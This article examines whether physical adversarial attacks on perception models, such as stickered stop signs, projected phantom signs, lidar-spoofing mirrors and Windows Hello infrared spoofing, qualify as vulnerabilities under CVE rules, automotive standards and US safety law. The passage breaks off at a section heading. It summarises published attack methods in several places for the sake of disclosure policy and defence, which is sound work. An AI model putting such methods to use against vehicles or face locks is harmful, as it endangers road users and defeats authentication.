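# Disclosure Norms for Adversarial Attacks That Exploit No Code Flaw

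## Attacks without a software bug, and how bugs are normally reported

A physical adversarial attack makes a camera, microphone or other sensor system misread the world by changing the objects, light or sound around it. The attacker does not alter the software, which runs as its programmers wrote it. Researchers have shown such attacks on road-sign recognition, lane keeping and face recognition. The customs for reporting security flaws to a vendor, the organisation that supplies the product, developed around programming mistakes, but whoever discovers a physical attack (here called the finder) may have no such mistake to report.

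In the best-known case, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it with a smartphone camera mounted on a car as they drove towards it. A passing driver would probably have taken the stickers for graffiti. The image classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of the sampled video frames and in every photograph taken from fixed positions. It classified every frame correctly when the sign had no stickers. The team had built the classifier themselves and cropped the images to the sign by hand, so the result applies to a research model, not to a car on sale.

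A buffer overflow is a typical security bug. A program sets aside room for a 64-character user name but copies in the input without checking its length. A longer name spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully may take over the program. An engineer can identify the faulty line and add a length check, often a single "if" statement. Once users install the patch, that attack stops working. The stop sign attack doesn't depend on a faulty line of code. The program runs the image through the numbers it learned in training and returns the label with the highest score, as designed.

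### The basic terms

A *perception model* is a trained model that turns sensor data, such as camera images, into labels, positions or identities. A *perceptual error* is a wrong output from such a model while its code runs as written. Many perceptual errors have causes other than an attack, such as rain or glare. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has made or altered to cause a perceptual error.

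In symbols, let $f$ be the model, $x$ a picture of the clean sign, $y$ its correct label ("stop") and $x'$ a picture of the sign with stickers on. Then

$$f(x) = y, \qquad f(x') \neq y,$$

while people still read $x'$ as $y$. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label $y^*$, say a speed limit, needs $f(x') = y^*$.

The condition about people matters because it covers alterations that are in plain view. Stickers on a stop sign, for example, are adversarial because a human driver would still stop. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, published a formal version in March 2020 that instead requires $x$ and $x'$ to differ by less than some small amount. That suits digital images, where the alteration can be too faint to see.

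A digital $x'$ has to work once. A sign at the roadside gives the camera a new $x'$ in every frame, because the distance and angle change as the car approaches and the light changes through the day. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, cameras miss very faint marks, and the attacker has no control over the background. Eykholt and colleagues therefore counted success over a set of views $v$, leaving out any view in which the model misread even the clean sign:

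$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\#\{v : f(x_v) = y \text{ and } f(x'_v) = y^*\}}{\#\{v : f(x_v) = y\}}$$

Their fixed positions gave 15 such views, from 5 to 40 feet away and from head-on to 60 degrees off.

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts an early dispute over whether any attack could survive this much variation. Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that realistic changes of view defeat physical attacks, but two other teams soon produced attacks that still worked. Lu's team replied that the stop-sign stickers did not fool object detectors, which have to find a sign in a whole scene. Eykholt's team then reported an improved version that did fool detectors.

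### Three families of attack

Stickers, posters and painted patterns exploit the trained model. The camera records the scene accurately. The fault, if it is one, lies in what the model learned to associate with a stop sign.

Other attacks exploit the sensor, so that the data are already wrong when they reach the model. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an attack that uses light-emitting diodes. Because many cameras record an image row by row, the lights produce stripes in the picture that people at the roadside cannot see. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on automated vehicles and list lasers, sound, electromagnetic interference and radio signals among the means. Their list omits heat, which would also belong here as a means of attacking thermal cameras. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025),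 an array of six mirrors caused a lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses, to detect an obstacle on a clear path, and the self-driving test vehicle braked violently to a halt.

An attack's medium alone does not determine which family it belongs to. Gupta and Passerone also describe an experiment in which a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and a model read it as 80. Although this attack used light, it belongs with the sticker attacks because the camera accurately recorded what was on the sign.

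In the remaining family of attacks, the attacker shows the system a plausible but false object, and the system reads the image correctly. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues call these objects phantoms in *Phantom of the ADAS*. They inserted a stop sign into a billboard advertisement for an eighth of a second, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. It also braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road. *bAdvertisement* (2022) hides the false sign in a printed poster, so the attacker does not have to visit the site. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) projected false lane lines in front of small research vehicles, which followed them. *Ghost Attack* (2026) uses nineteenth-century optical illusions to attack face recognition without access to the model, the hardware or the person being impersonated.

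The formula above does not fit phantoms well, because a person shown the billboard frame will also answer "a stop sign". That label correctly describes the picture, but there is no real stop sign on the road. Nassi and colleagues write that phantoms are "definitely not bugs" and attribute them to models that were not trained to tell real objects from fake ones.

### From a model's error to a product's behaviour

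A car need not act on a single frame. Suppose the model misreads 60% of frames, and the car behaves wrongly only after three misread frames in a row. If the frames were independent, like tosses of a weighted coin, the chance that any given three are all wrong would be

$$0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.216,$$

or 21.6%. An approach to a sign lasts longer than three frames, though. Over ten frames the same assumption gives roughly a 70% chance of at least one run of three.

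Errors in real frames are not independent. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a perception component is safe, explains that rain disturbing the sensor may cause a separate error in each frame, while the reflective surface of an oncoming car causes the same error in every frame because the surface is still there. A sticker is also a surface, so its errors may persist in the same way. At the same 60% error rate, the grouping of errors can make a run of three misread frames certain or impossible. A model that misreads the first six of ten frames produces such a run, but one that repeats the pattern wrong, wrong, right, wrong, right never does.

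Long runs of perception errors occur even without an attacker. In standard driving datasets, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, found a false detection that persisted for 39 frames, about 19 seconds, and a real vehicle ahead that a detector missed for about 16 seconds. Simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) suggest that the length of the longest detection gap affects collisions much more than the share of frames in which an object is detected. Raising that share above about 75% did not prevent more collisions.

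An attack's results against a model alone can differ greatly from its results against the whole system. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested published stop-sign attacks on a simulated car at 25 to 35 mph. The best of these attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time against the model alone, but the car never ran the sign because it always registered the sign before the last point at which it could brake. However, the simulation dropped detections at random, at the rate measured for each stretch of road. This again assumes that misses are independent, and it may break up long runs of misses. The same team then designed attacks around the whole driving system and raised the violation rate by about 70%, so the earlier result did not guarantee safety.

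Real cars gave a similar picture. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried to hide signs from four commercial models. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, source model and car, 28 had no effect, while the other two hid the stop sign from one car in all three runs. Part of the explanation seems to be memory. Three of the four cars, after seeing a sign for one second, still held it a minute after the testers had removed it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed on every stretch of the approach; to plant a false one, it has to succeed on only one. With a success rate $f_i$ on stretch $i$ of $m$ equal stretches, and independence between them,

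$$P(\text{hide}) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} f_i, \qquad P(\text{plant}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{m} (1 - f_i).$$

At 50% on each of five stretches, hiding works 3% of the time and planting 97%.

Other parts of a product can help or hinder an attacker. Driving systems track objects from frame to frame partly to absorb detection errors. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) found that attacks aimed only at the detector needed a success rate above 98% to disturb the tracking. Their own attack, aimed at the tracker, succeeded almost every time after altering three frames on average. A finder who has tested an attack only on the detection model therefore cannot yet tell the vendor whether it would change what the car does.

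### How a bug is normally reported

Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor first and publishing after an agreed or announced time. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) write that the security community has some thirty years of established practice.

1. Report. The finder sends the vendor the affected version number and an input that crashes the program. If the vendor does not answer, or many vendors ship the same code, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can pass the report on.
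2. Triage. The vendor's staff run the input, watch the program crash and find the line responsible. They also rate the severity, commonly with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a set of standard questions into a number.
3. Fix. An engineer adds the length check, and the vendor tests an update.
4. Identifier. An organisation with authority from the CVE programme, often the vendor itself, assigns the bug a public number. MITRE, the American non-profit that manages the programme, handles disputes. In practice the number often exists before the fix does.
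5. Publication. The vendor releases the update with a notice of which versions need it, and the finder is free to publish the details.

The time between report and publication is the embargo, which is meant to get the update to users before attackers learn of the bug.

Four institutions support this routine. The CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives one public number to each vulnerability that meets the programme's definition. The CWE catalogue (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists general types of fault, called weaknesses. For example, "copying without checking the length" is a weakness, and the bug in one version of one program is an instance of it. A disclosure policy is a vendor's published statement of where to send reports, which products and kinds of finding it accepts (its scope), and how it will treat finders. It often includes a promise not to sue those who follow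 the rules (a safe harbour). A bounty programme pays for reports within its scope.

### Three assumptions under strain

The routine takes for granted that there is a discrete fault, that somebody owns it and that a patch can remove it.

Triage of the buffer overflow depends on whether the program crashes. The stickered sign instead has a success rate, which holds for one model under particular conditions. Cattell and colleagues point out that users expect a trained model to make mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one message is of little use, while a report of an easy, repeatable way past the filter is valuable. For reports in between, the vendor has to judge case by case whether the failure is more than ordinary error. The stop-sign attack is repeatable, so a report of it is closer to the valuable kind, but there is still no faulty line of code to find.

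It is also unclear who owns the flaw. The 2020 CERT/CC note places the vulnerability in the algorithm, meaning the standard way of training neural networks, so it lists no vendor and CERT/CC notified none. Even when a product does misbehave, the cause may lie partly elsewhere. The two attacks that worked on a commercial car in tests by Wang and colleagues used patterns computed on other models, without any knowledge of the carmaker's own. The team reported the attacks to the carmaker, the obvious recipient. When a phantom appears on a hacked billboard, a third party owns the screen.

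A fix may require retraining the model, changing its architecture or narrowing its stated purpose. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended training on adversarial examples, which makes attacks harder without ruling them out. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a small test of such hardening. The researchers fixed two printed strips to a real 35 mph sign, photographed it from four distances and gave the pictures to standard and hardened versions of four models. The standard versions read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases and the hardened versions in 12. The hardened versions were still wrong a quarter of the time, even though the researchers had not tailored the strips to them, as a determined attacker might.

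## Whether a perceptual error is a vulnerability

A finder who wants a CVE identifier for the stickered stop sign has to show that it meets the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability. The *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) contain this definition and bind numbering authorities, the organisations that assign identifiers. The current version, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026.

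### The definition and its parts

The definition has two parts, separated by a semicolon. Under the first, a vulnerability is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit, causing a "negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". This means the attacker reads what they should not, tampers with data or decisions, or stops the product from working. Under the second, a vulnerability is a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", meaning a rule about what the product must not let an attacker do.

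| Part | Buffer overflow | Stickered stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | The program copies input without checking its length | The model takes an altered sign for a different sign |
| Product | One version of a named program | A car with a camera that reads signs |
| Exploitation | The attacker enters an overlong name | The attacker puts stickers on the sign |
| Impact | The attacker's code runs on the machine | The car acts on a false sign, if the error gets that far |
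| Security policy | Strangers must not run code | Strangers must not change what the car reads, if the product has such a policy |

No part of the definition requires a coding error. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) quotes an older CERT/CC definition with the same wording about security policy. CERT/CC lists software defects as one possible cause, along with configuration and design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems, and changes in the environment. The CVE rules cite the identifier for MD5, a method of computing a short fingerprint of a file. Even a correct implementation of MD5 is insecure, because faster computers have made it practical to produce two files with the same fingerprint.

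The rulebook uses "must" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for options. Most of the rules relevant to perceptual errors are recommendations. The programme also expects numbering authorities to use their judgment in complicated cases, so two authorities could decide the same case differently without breaking a rule.

### The argument for the stop sign

The case for treating a sticker attack as a vulnerability needs five premises:

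1. A sign reader that takes a stickered stop sign for a speed limit has a weakness.
2. The sign reader is part of a product.
3. An attacker can cause the error on purpose.
4. The error has a security impact.
5. The error violates a security policy of the product, written or implied.

The CWE catalogue supports calling a perceptual error a weakness. The relevant entry, CWE-1039, is reproduced in GCVE's *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism*, a page in a public vulnerability database. It covers products that use machine learning or a similar technique to recognise images or sound, and that do not "properly detect or handle" inputs altered to cause misrecognition. But in 2020 Spring and colleagues wrote that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew how its makers had defended it. If no model handles such inputs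 properly, the entry applies to all of them and cannot distinguish a careless design from a good one.

The sign reader also has to be part of a product, because a CVE record must name at least one affected product. Eykholt's experiment used a research classifier, which isn't a product, but Wang, Xie and colleagues hid a stop sign from a commercial car. Their result also shows that an attacker can cause the error on purpose, at least with that sign and that pattern. But most of the team's attempts on commercial cars failed, so a finder has to test the product in question rather than just cite published attacks on other models.

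Under Rule 4.1.2, numbering authorities should not treat a condition as a vulnerability if it has no security impact. A misread frame that does not change the car's behaviour therefore does not qualify. The rule's examples of impact are that an attacker gains access, that the target becomes less available, or that the attacker violates the security policy in some other way. A phantom that makes a car stop in the road arguably makes the car less available. A hidden stop sign is harder to classify, because nobody gains access to anything and the car keeps driving. The car's false picture of the road could be called a loss of integrity, but glare that hides the sign has the same effect. The examples do not include danger to people, which safety engineers classify separately as a safety defect.

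That leaves the last item in the rule's list, "another violation of security policy". A policy violation itself counts as an impact, so a finder who can show one has satisfied both of the last two premises. Without one, the claim of an impact also looks weak. The argument for the stop sign therefore depends mostly on whether the car has a security policy that the stickers violate.

### Physical attacks and imperfect detection

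Under rule 4.1.4, a physical attack should not count as a vulnerability unless a specific security feature, a supported claim or a policy defends the product against it. Read literally, the rule excludes an attack that puts stickers on a stop sign, unless the carmaker has built in or promised some resistance to altered signs.

The examples under the rule point to a narrower meaning of "physical attack". One product deletes its user's data after a number of failed logins, and another starts only with approved components. An attacker who gets round either defence has found a vulnerability. Theft and damage do not count by themselves, nor does access to a processor, memory or the wiring between them. In all of these examples the attacker has the device in hand, and a maker can reasonably argue that it cannot protect a laptop from somebody who has taken it apart. That argument does not apply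 to an attack through a road sign, because the attacker never touches the car. The car has to read signs that strangers can reach, much as a web server has to accept requests from strangers. The rules do not define "physical attack", so a numbering authority can defend either reading.

Some attacks on sensors fit better under rule 4.1.5, which concerns brute force. Jamming a radio frequency should not count as a vulnerability, although failing to use common defences against jamming may. Dazzling a camera with a strong lamp looks like the optical equivalent of jamming. A light pattern that makes the camera report a particular false object does not, because it depends on the precision of the pattern rather than the power of the light.

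Under Rule 4.1.6, the ability to get past "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" should not count as a vulnerability either, unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific vulnerability. Exploit mitigations are features that make bugs harder to exploit. Because the rule lists "detection" alongside them, the word most naturally means detecting attacks, as a virus scanner does, rather than detecting signs, as a sign reader does. On that reading, the rule has no bearing on road signs.

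The reasoning behind the rule on imperfect detection still fits perception models rather well. People already know that virus scanners miss some viruses, so a separate identifier for every miss would swamp the CVE list without telling users anything new. People also know that perception models misread some signs. A numbering authority that wanted to refuse an identifier for the stop sign attack would therefore find more suitable wording in the rule on physical attacks, but a better reason in the detection rule.

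The wording of 4.1.6 is new. In the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.1.0*, from May 2025, the exception was for a product that "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so". A product advertised as recognising stop signs might have met that test. The programme describes the change as a clarification, and both versions introduce their exceptions with "for example", so an explicit claim may still count. But a finder who relies on the exceptions now listed has to show either a specific flaw or a technique that is fundamentally ineffective, and the second is hard to argue if the model reads every clean sign correctly.

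### Rules that help the finder

Under rule 4.2.3, numbering authorities must not use the type of technology as the only basis for deciding whether to assign a CVE identifier, and the rule's examples include artificial intelligence and machine learning. A vendor therefore cannot refuse an identifier for the stop-sign attack merely because the fault lies in a trained model, but it can still refuse because it regards the attack as physical or sees no violated policy. At a workshop in October 2024, presenters listed technology-neutral assignment among the three biggest changes to the rules (CVE Program, 2024). The programme's working group on AI was still asking at that workshop what it means for a model to have a vulnerability, and it recorded that not all issues with AI models are in scope.

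A product can also become vulnerable while its code stays the same. Rule 4.1.13 allows numbering authorities to recognise new vulnerabilities, or new types of them, when the world changes. Its examples are growing computing power, as with MD5, and changed attitudes to sending data unencrypted. Spring and colleagues similarly argue that buildings were not vulnerable to aircraft before aircraft existed, and that machine-learning systems were not vulnerable to stickers on stop signs before self-driving cars existed. This comparison answers the objection that image classifiers have always made such mistakes. However, the rule uses the word "may", so it does not oblige numbering authorities to act.

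Under the tie-breaker, rule 4.4.3, a numbering authority that has made a reasonable, good-faith effort but still cannot reach a clear decision should assign an identifier, so that people can refer to the "vulnerability-like" issue. Much of the argument over the stop sign is open, so the rule would seem to settle the case in the finder's favour if the authority is in doubt. It does not apply to an authority that reaches a clear decision by reading "physical attack" literally.

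A finder has some recourse if a vendor declines to assign an identifier. If the attack is already public and the vendor declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body in the CVE programme must decide whether a vulnerability exists. Before publication, a finder whose vendor sees no vulnerability has to go through the dispute procedure. Under rule 4.1.1, other numbering authorities should accept a vendor's finding that its own product has a vulnerability, so that finding is much harder to overturn than a refusal.

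### An accepted error rate as a security policy

A security policy can be implied, so a carmaker need not have written down that strangers must not change what its cars read. But it is hard to work out what policy is implied for a model that everybody expects to make some mistakes. The CVE Program's working group ran into the same problem with large language models. According to the workshop notes, a model that violates an explicit or implicit security policy could warrant an identifier, but providers are generally not specific about what their models will not generate.

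Spring and colleagues suggest that the security policy might be a measurable quantity, the rate of false alarms and misses that a maker accepts when releasing a classifier. An attacker who can produce otherwise rare inputs at will pushes the error rate above the accepted level and so violates the policy.

Take a face lock that wrongly accepts 1 random face in 50,000 but half of all faces that an attacker has crafted to fool it. Write $D$ for the faces of ordinary strangers and $A$ for the crafted ones:

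$$P_{x \sim D}(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{50{,}000} = 0.002\%, \qquad P_{x \sim A}(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{2} = 50\%.$$

A crafted face succeeds 25,000 times as often as a random one. Whether that violates the policy depends on what "1 in 50,000" promises.

The maker's promised figure may describe an average over ordinary strangers. If so, the attack doesn't break the promise, because the maker could repeat the measurement with new volunteers and get the same figure.

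Or perhaps it limits the share of wrong acceptances in actual use. If a fraction $p$ of all attempts by people other than the owner involve crafted faces, that share is

$$\frac{1-p}{50{,}000} + \frac{p}{2}.$$

If one attempt in every thousand is crafted, the rate rises to about 1 in 1,900, far above the limit. But on this reading, the lock has no vulnerability until someone attacks it. That conflicts with the CVE definition, under which a weakness is a vulnerability if somebody *can* exploit it.

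The figure could also limit the chance of success for anyone other than the owner, however carefully they have prepared. On this reading the attack plainly violates the policy. It is the natural reading for a lock, because people want a lock to keep out those who are trying to get in. The gap widens further if the lock allows several tries. Over five independent tries, a random stranger has a 1 in 10,000 chance and the attacker 97%. (If a given mask either always works or never does, five tries with the same mask leave the attacker at 50%.)

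The natural reading of the policy is less clear for a system that reads road signs. Suppose a carmaker accepts that its cars misread 1% of signs, and one sign in 10,000 carries stickers that cause a misreading 85% of the time. The overall error rate rises only to about 1.008%. This average hides the attack almost completely, and the carmaker could truthfully say that its cars perform as specified. The attack violates the policy only if the accepted error rate applies to each sign separately, including tampered signs, and whether it does is in dispute.

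Spring and colleagues concede that security analysts can find statistical policies of this kind difficult to reason about. One practical difficulty is deciding how much evidence a finder must provide. For the face lock, 20 attempts are plenty, because if crafted faces did no better than random ones, the chance of even one success would be 0.04%. But a sign reader that misreads 5% of clean signs has a 64% chance of making at least one error in 20 independent readings with no attacker present. A single error, which would be strong evidence against the lock, is therefore no evidence that stickers fool the sign reader. The finder has to compare error rates with and without the stickers, under otherwise equal conditions.

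### Two face locks, a road sign and a T-shirt

Windows Hello, Microsoft's system for logging in to a computer by face, is the clearest case in which a vendor accepted a perceptual error as a vulnerability. By default it relies on a near-infrared camera. In *Red Bleed*, Hu, Wang and Chang (2025) explain that people considered such cameras secure because ordinary screens cannot show near-infrared pictures. The team modified a liquid-crystal display to show them, for less than 400 dollars, and played near-infrared videos of 22 volunteers to Windows Hello cameras from Dell, HP and Lenovo. The system accepted every volunteer's video. Videos that the team generated from ordinary colour footage worked 97.93% of the time, although the method needed at least one matching near-infrared picture of the person. The attack failed when the team switched on enhanced anti-spoofing, an optional setting that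 adds the colour camera.

Hu and colleagues reported the attack to Microsoft and to the vendors of the three camera modules. Microsoft confirmed it, assigned CVE-2025-26644 and released a patch in April 2025. Microsoft's description in the official record, the CVE Program's *Windows Hello Spoofing Vulnerability* (2025), follows the title of CWE-1039 almost word for word. Microsoft rated the severity at 5.1 out of 10. The score is lower because the attack is complex and the attacker must be at the computer, and higher because the attack requires no account and no action by the owner. Microsoft rated the impact on integrity as high and the impact on confidentiality as none, although someone who unlocks a laptop can usually read what is on it.

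This is an easy case under the current rules, though they do not apply to identifiers assigned before they took effect. The attack is physical, but the login is a specific security feature meant to keep strangers out. The attacker gains access, which is the first impact that rule 4.1.2 mentions. The protection that would have stopped the attack was off by default, and numbering authorities should treat default settings that enable direct exploitation as vulnerabilities. The cheap infrared screen is also the kind of change in the world that rule 4.1.13 describes. The default setting let in an impostor for all 22 volunteers, so it comes close to being fundamentally ineffective against this attack, even if anti-spoofing is an inherently imperfect detection technique.

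The case is a weaker precedent for stickers than Microsoft's description suggests. The system correctly recognised the owner's face but accepted a recording of it as a living person. Nobody altered a face so that the model would take it for someone else's. In that respect, the attack resembles the phantoms on billboards more than the stickers on the stop sign.

A closer example of a fault in a trained model is CVE-2019-8760, a Face ID vulnerability cited by Spring and colleagues. Apple fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models" but published no details of its response, so the case reveals little about the attack. It shows that a vendor can accept a vulnerability and publish a fix for it when the stated fix is a better model rather than corrected code.

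The stop sign case involves no such vendor decision. A finder can identify a product, the commercial car that missed the sign, and show a repeatable attack that changes what the car registers. A numbering authority could assign an identifier without breaking any rule if it takes "physical attack" to mean an attack on the device and accepts an implied policy against strangers controlling the car. The rules also allow an authority that reads the term literally to refuse. The wording more plainly supports refusal, but the reasons for it concern devices in an attacker's hands. Those reasons give little support to a refusal for a car that strangers can mislead from the roadside.

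The patterned T-shirt made two widely used detection models overlook the person wearing it. Whether that error is a vulnerability depends on the product that uses the model. In a shop's visitor counter, the error leaves one person out of the count, which has no apparent security impact. In an intruder alarm, the impact is obvious, but an alarm is a detection technique under rule 4.1.6, so the finder has to show that it is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw. In a car that brakes for pedestrians, the error endangers the wearer, so it would be an attack only if someone dressed another person in the shirt. Because the pattern and the model are the same in all three cases, a vendor cannot determine from a test of the model alone whether its product has a vulnerability.

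### Whether a promise to authenticate explains the difference

Both of the products with identifiers are locks, and the maker of a lock promises that only the enrolled person can get in. That promise, which the stop sign case lacks, is a security policy that nobody needs to infer. Violating it gives the attacker access, and the login is the kind of security feature that the rule on physical attacks requires. If a carmaker stated in its manual, with evidence, that its cars reject altered and projected signs, the exception in that rule would cover the stop sign too, even though the stickers, the sign and the model would be unchanged.

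This explanation has the awkward implication that a vendor that promises less has fewer vulnerabilities. A carmaker that tells drivers to check every sign would be better placed to refuse a report than one that has worked on resisting attacks and said so. The word "implicit" in the definition partly prevents this, because a vendor can't remove an implied policy by keeping quiet. How much it helps depends on what numbering authorities are willing to infer, which the rules leave to their judgment.

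Two cases are a small sample, and they share more than the promise. Microsoft and Apple could both send users an update, and Microsoft assigned the Windows Hello identifier itself. Hu and colleagues took their finding to the vendors. Many researchers who study attacks on models may never ask for an identifier. Spring and colleagues saw no clear line of communication between that research community and the people who deploy and manage the systems. Sticker attacks might therefore be missing from the CVE list because nobody submitted them, not because a numbering authority examined them and found no broken promise.

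The promise also does not make every wrong acceptance a vulnerability. A random stranger gets past the face lock once in 50,000 tries, and the maker accepted that error when it released the product. The promise does mean that the policy covers people who set out to deceive the lock. Whether a perceptual error is a vulnerability remains unsettled for products that do not authenticate anyone.

### How many CVE records concern perception

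The CVE list offers few further cases. In July 2026, GCVE's database showed six entries under CWE-1039, but three were copies, from GitHub's advisory database, of the other three. Of the three distinct vulnerabilities, only the one in Windows Hello concerns perception, and it isn't a sticker attack. Another is in AiDex, an application in which a logged-in user could list other people's credentials by misusing the chatbot. The third is in Snort, a program that inspects network traffic for attacks, and it affects several Cisco products. A flaw in the part of Snort that handles file transfers let an attacker get a malicious file past it.

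The Cisco record illustrates an exception to the rule on imperfect detection. Traffic inspection will always miss something, but in this case Cisco could name the faulty component, so the failure is a specific vulnerability in an implementation.

However, searching by weakness number gives only a rough count. The search misses the Face ID flaw, even though the fix was to improve the models, and it includes a flaw in a file-transfer component that the number doesn't seem to fit. Whoever writes a record chooses its weakness number, so the CVE list could well contain more than one perceptual error.

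Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of several AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. The system followed an "actor-critic" pattern, in which one agent proposes an answer and another criticises it. It sorted the records into those unrelated to AI, those about the AI supply chain (ordinary flaws in the software around AI models) and those about adversarial attacks on AI. It then matched the adversarial group to a taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the American standards institute.

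About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, concerned AI. Of these, about 1,340 (1.05% of all records) were supply-chain flaws and about 670 (0.52%) were adversarial. Adversarial records became more frequent from 2024, though Maugeri found that some kinds of attack in the taxonomy hardly appeared.

The figure of 670 is far larger than the three records under CWE-1039, but it includes more than perceptual errors because the NIST taxonomy also covers poisoned training data and manipulated chatbots. The category is also so rare that a small rate of sorting errors could greatly inflate the total. If the system had wrongly placed one in 200 of the other records in the adversarial group, those mistakes alone would have produced about 640 entries.

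## Vulnerability, performance limit or safety defect

Even if a carmaker refuses a CVE identifier for the stickered stop sign, its car still misreads the sign. Safety engineers would call this a *functional insufficiency*, a limit in what a correctly built system can perceive or do. A regulator would ask whether it is a *safety defect*, a fault or shortfall that creates an unreasonable risk of injury.

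Who handles a report tends to depend on the term used for the problem. A vulnerability usually goes to a product security team, which agrees an embargo with the finder and tries to ship a patch. A functional insufficiency goes to the engineers who designed the feature. They work to their own development schedule and may switch the feature off in conditions it cannot handle. A safety defect goes to the staff who answer to the regulator. The law sets their deadline, and the usual remedy is a recall.

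### How each profession draws its line

The engineers' term comes from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). This standard covers cars that behave dangerously although nothing in them is broken, whereas the older ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. The cause may be a gap in the specification, such as not stating that a number on an advertisement is not a speed limit, or a shortfall in performance, such as a camera being unable to make out a sign in fog. Either one does harm only under a *triggering condition*, such as the fog. The standard's remedies include changing the system, restricting the function and handing control back to the driver.

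A model that misreads a stickered sign fits this description well. In ISO 21448, ISO lists poor robustness to variations in sensor input among the causes of danger, and considers such causes particularly relevant to machine learning. But the standard does not apply to "cybersecurity threats". According to a table in its introduction, ISO 21448 covers weather, other road users and the shortcomings of AI algorithms, while a different standard covers attacks on security vulnerabilities.

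The standard for attacks is ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). It defines a weakness as a "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour", and a vulnerability as a weakness that somebody can exploit through deliberate actions. Like the CVE definition, it doesn't require a programming mistake. Its first example of a weakness is a missing requirement or specification, which is also one of the two kinds of functional insufficiency, so the same gap can fall under both standards.

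The definition still requires an attack to compromise an attribute worth protecting, such as confidentiality, integrity or availability, in a way that can harm a road user. A finder can argue that a car's record of the speed limit has lost its integrity. The finder has a stronger case here than under the CVE rules, whose examples of impact leave out danger to people. A vendor that wants a narrower definition can find one in NIST's glossary, whose entry for *weakness* repeats the ISO/SAE wording but also gives a definition from another NIST publication, where weaknesses are "poor coding practices".

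Under the US National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, a defect can lie in a vehicle's performance as well as in its construction, components or materials. The defect concerns safety if it exposes the public to an "unreasonable risk of accidents occurring because of the design, construction, or performance" of the vehicle. Neither definition refers to code or attackers. The Act does not define "unreasonable", and in practice much depends on how often the failure happens and how badly it can hurt people.

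### One wrong speed limit, four causes

The table gives four ways a car could display a speed limit of 90 km/h on a street where the limit is 30 km/h.

| Cause | Would a driver be misled? | ISO 21448 | ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow covers the 30 sign, so the car keeps the limit from the previous road | Quite possibly | Applies (weather) | No attack |
| An advertisement shows "90" in a circle | No | Applies (surroundings) | No attack |
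| A prankster projects a 90 sign onto a wall | Usually not | Unclear | Applies, if the speed limit reading is worth protecting |
| Someone has put a pattern on the 30 sign, computed so that the model reads 90 | No | Excludes the attack | Applies, on the same condition |

The snow and the advertisement cause *natural* errors, and the projection and the pattern cause *induced* ones. Under American law, the question for all four is whether the risk is unreasonable.

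The projection is hard to classify because ISO 21448 covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", including misuse by other people on the road, but not deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. A prankster with a projector does not touch the car, and people do play such pranks. A safety engineer could reasonably treat the case as a safety issue or pass it to the security team.

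The same object can cause both natural and induced errors. For *bAdvertisement*, the researchers printed a lottery advertisement with a row of winning numbers and fixed it to the back of a car. They had changed one number from 35 to 30 because the driver-assistance device under test, a Mobileye 630 PRO in the car behind, did not recognise 35 km/h signs. The device mistook the altered number for a 30 km/h sign and an unaltered number for a 50 km/h sign. The original advertisement could have caused the second error without anyone intending it. *bAdvertisement* also cites a Tesla that slowed to a stop for a Burger King sign and another that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light.

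Heat can likewise cause errors with or without an attacker. *Not a Software Bug or Hack* (Parker, 2026) reports on a study of thermal cameras presented at a security symposium. A hot object near the road can make a pedestrian fade from the picture or create a false obstacle, whether the object is industrial machinery or something an attacker put there. False obstacles appeared in up to 91% of trials, but that is the worst result in one set of tests, not a rate to expect on the road. Some attackers copy natural conditions. Gupta and Passerone describe a pattern that looks like dirt on the road and makes a lane-keeping system steer left.

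### What changes besides intent

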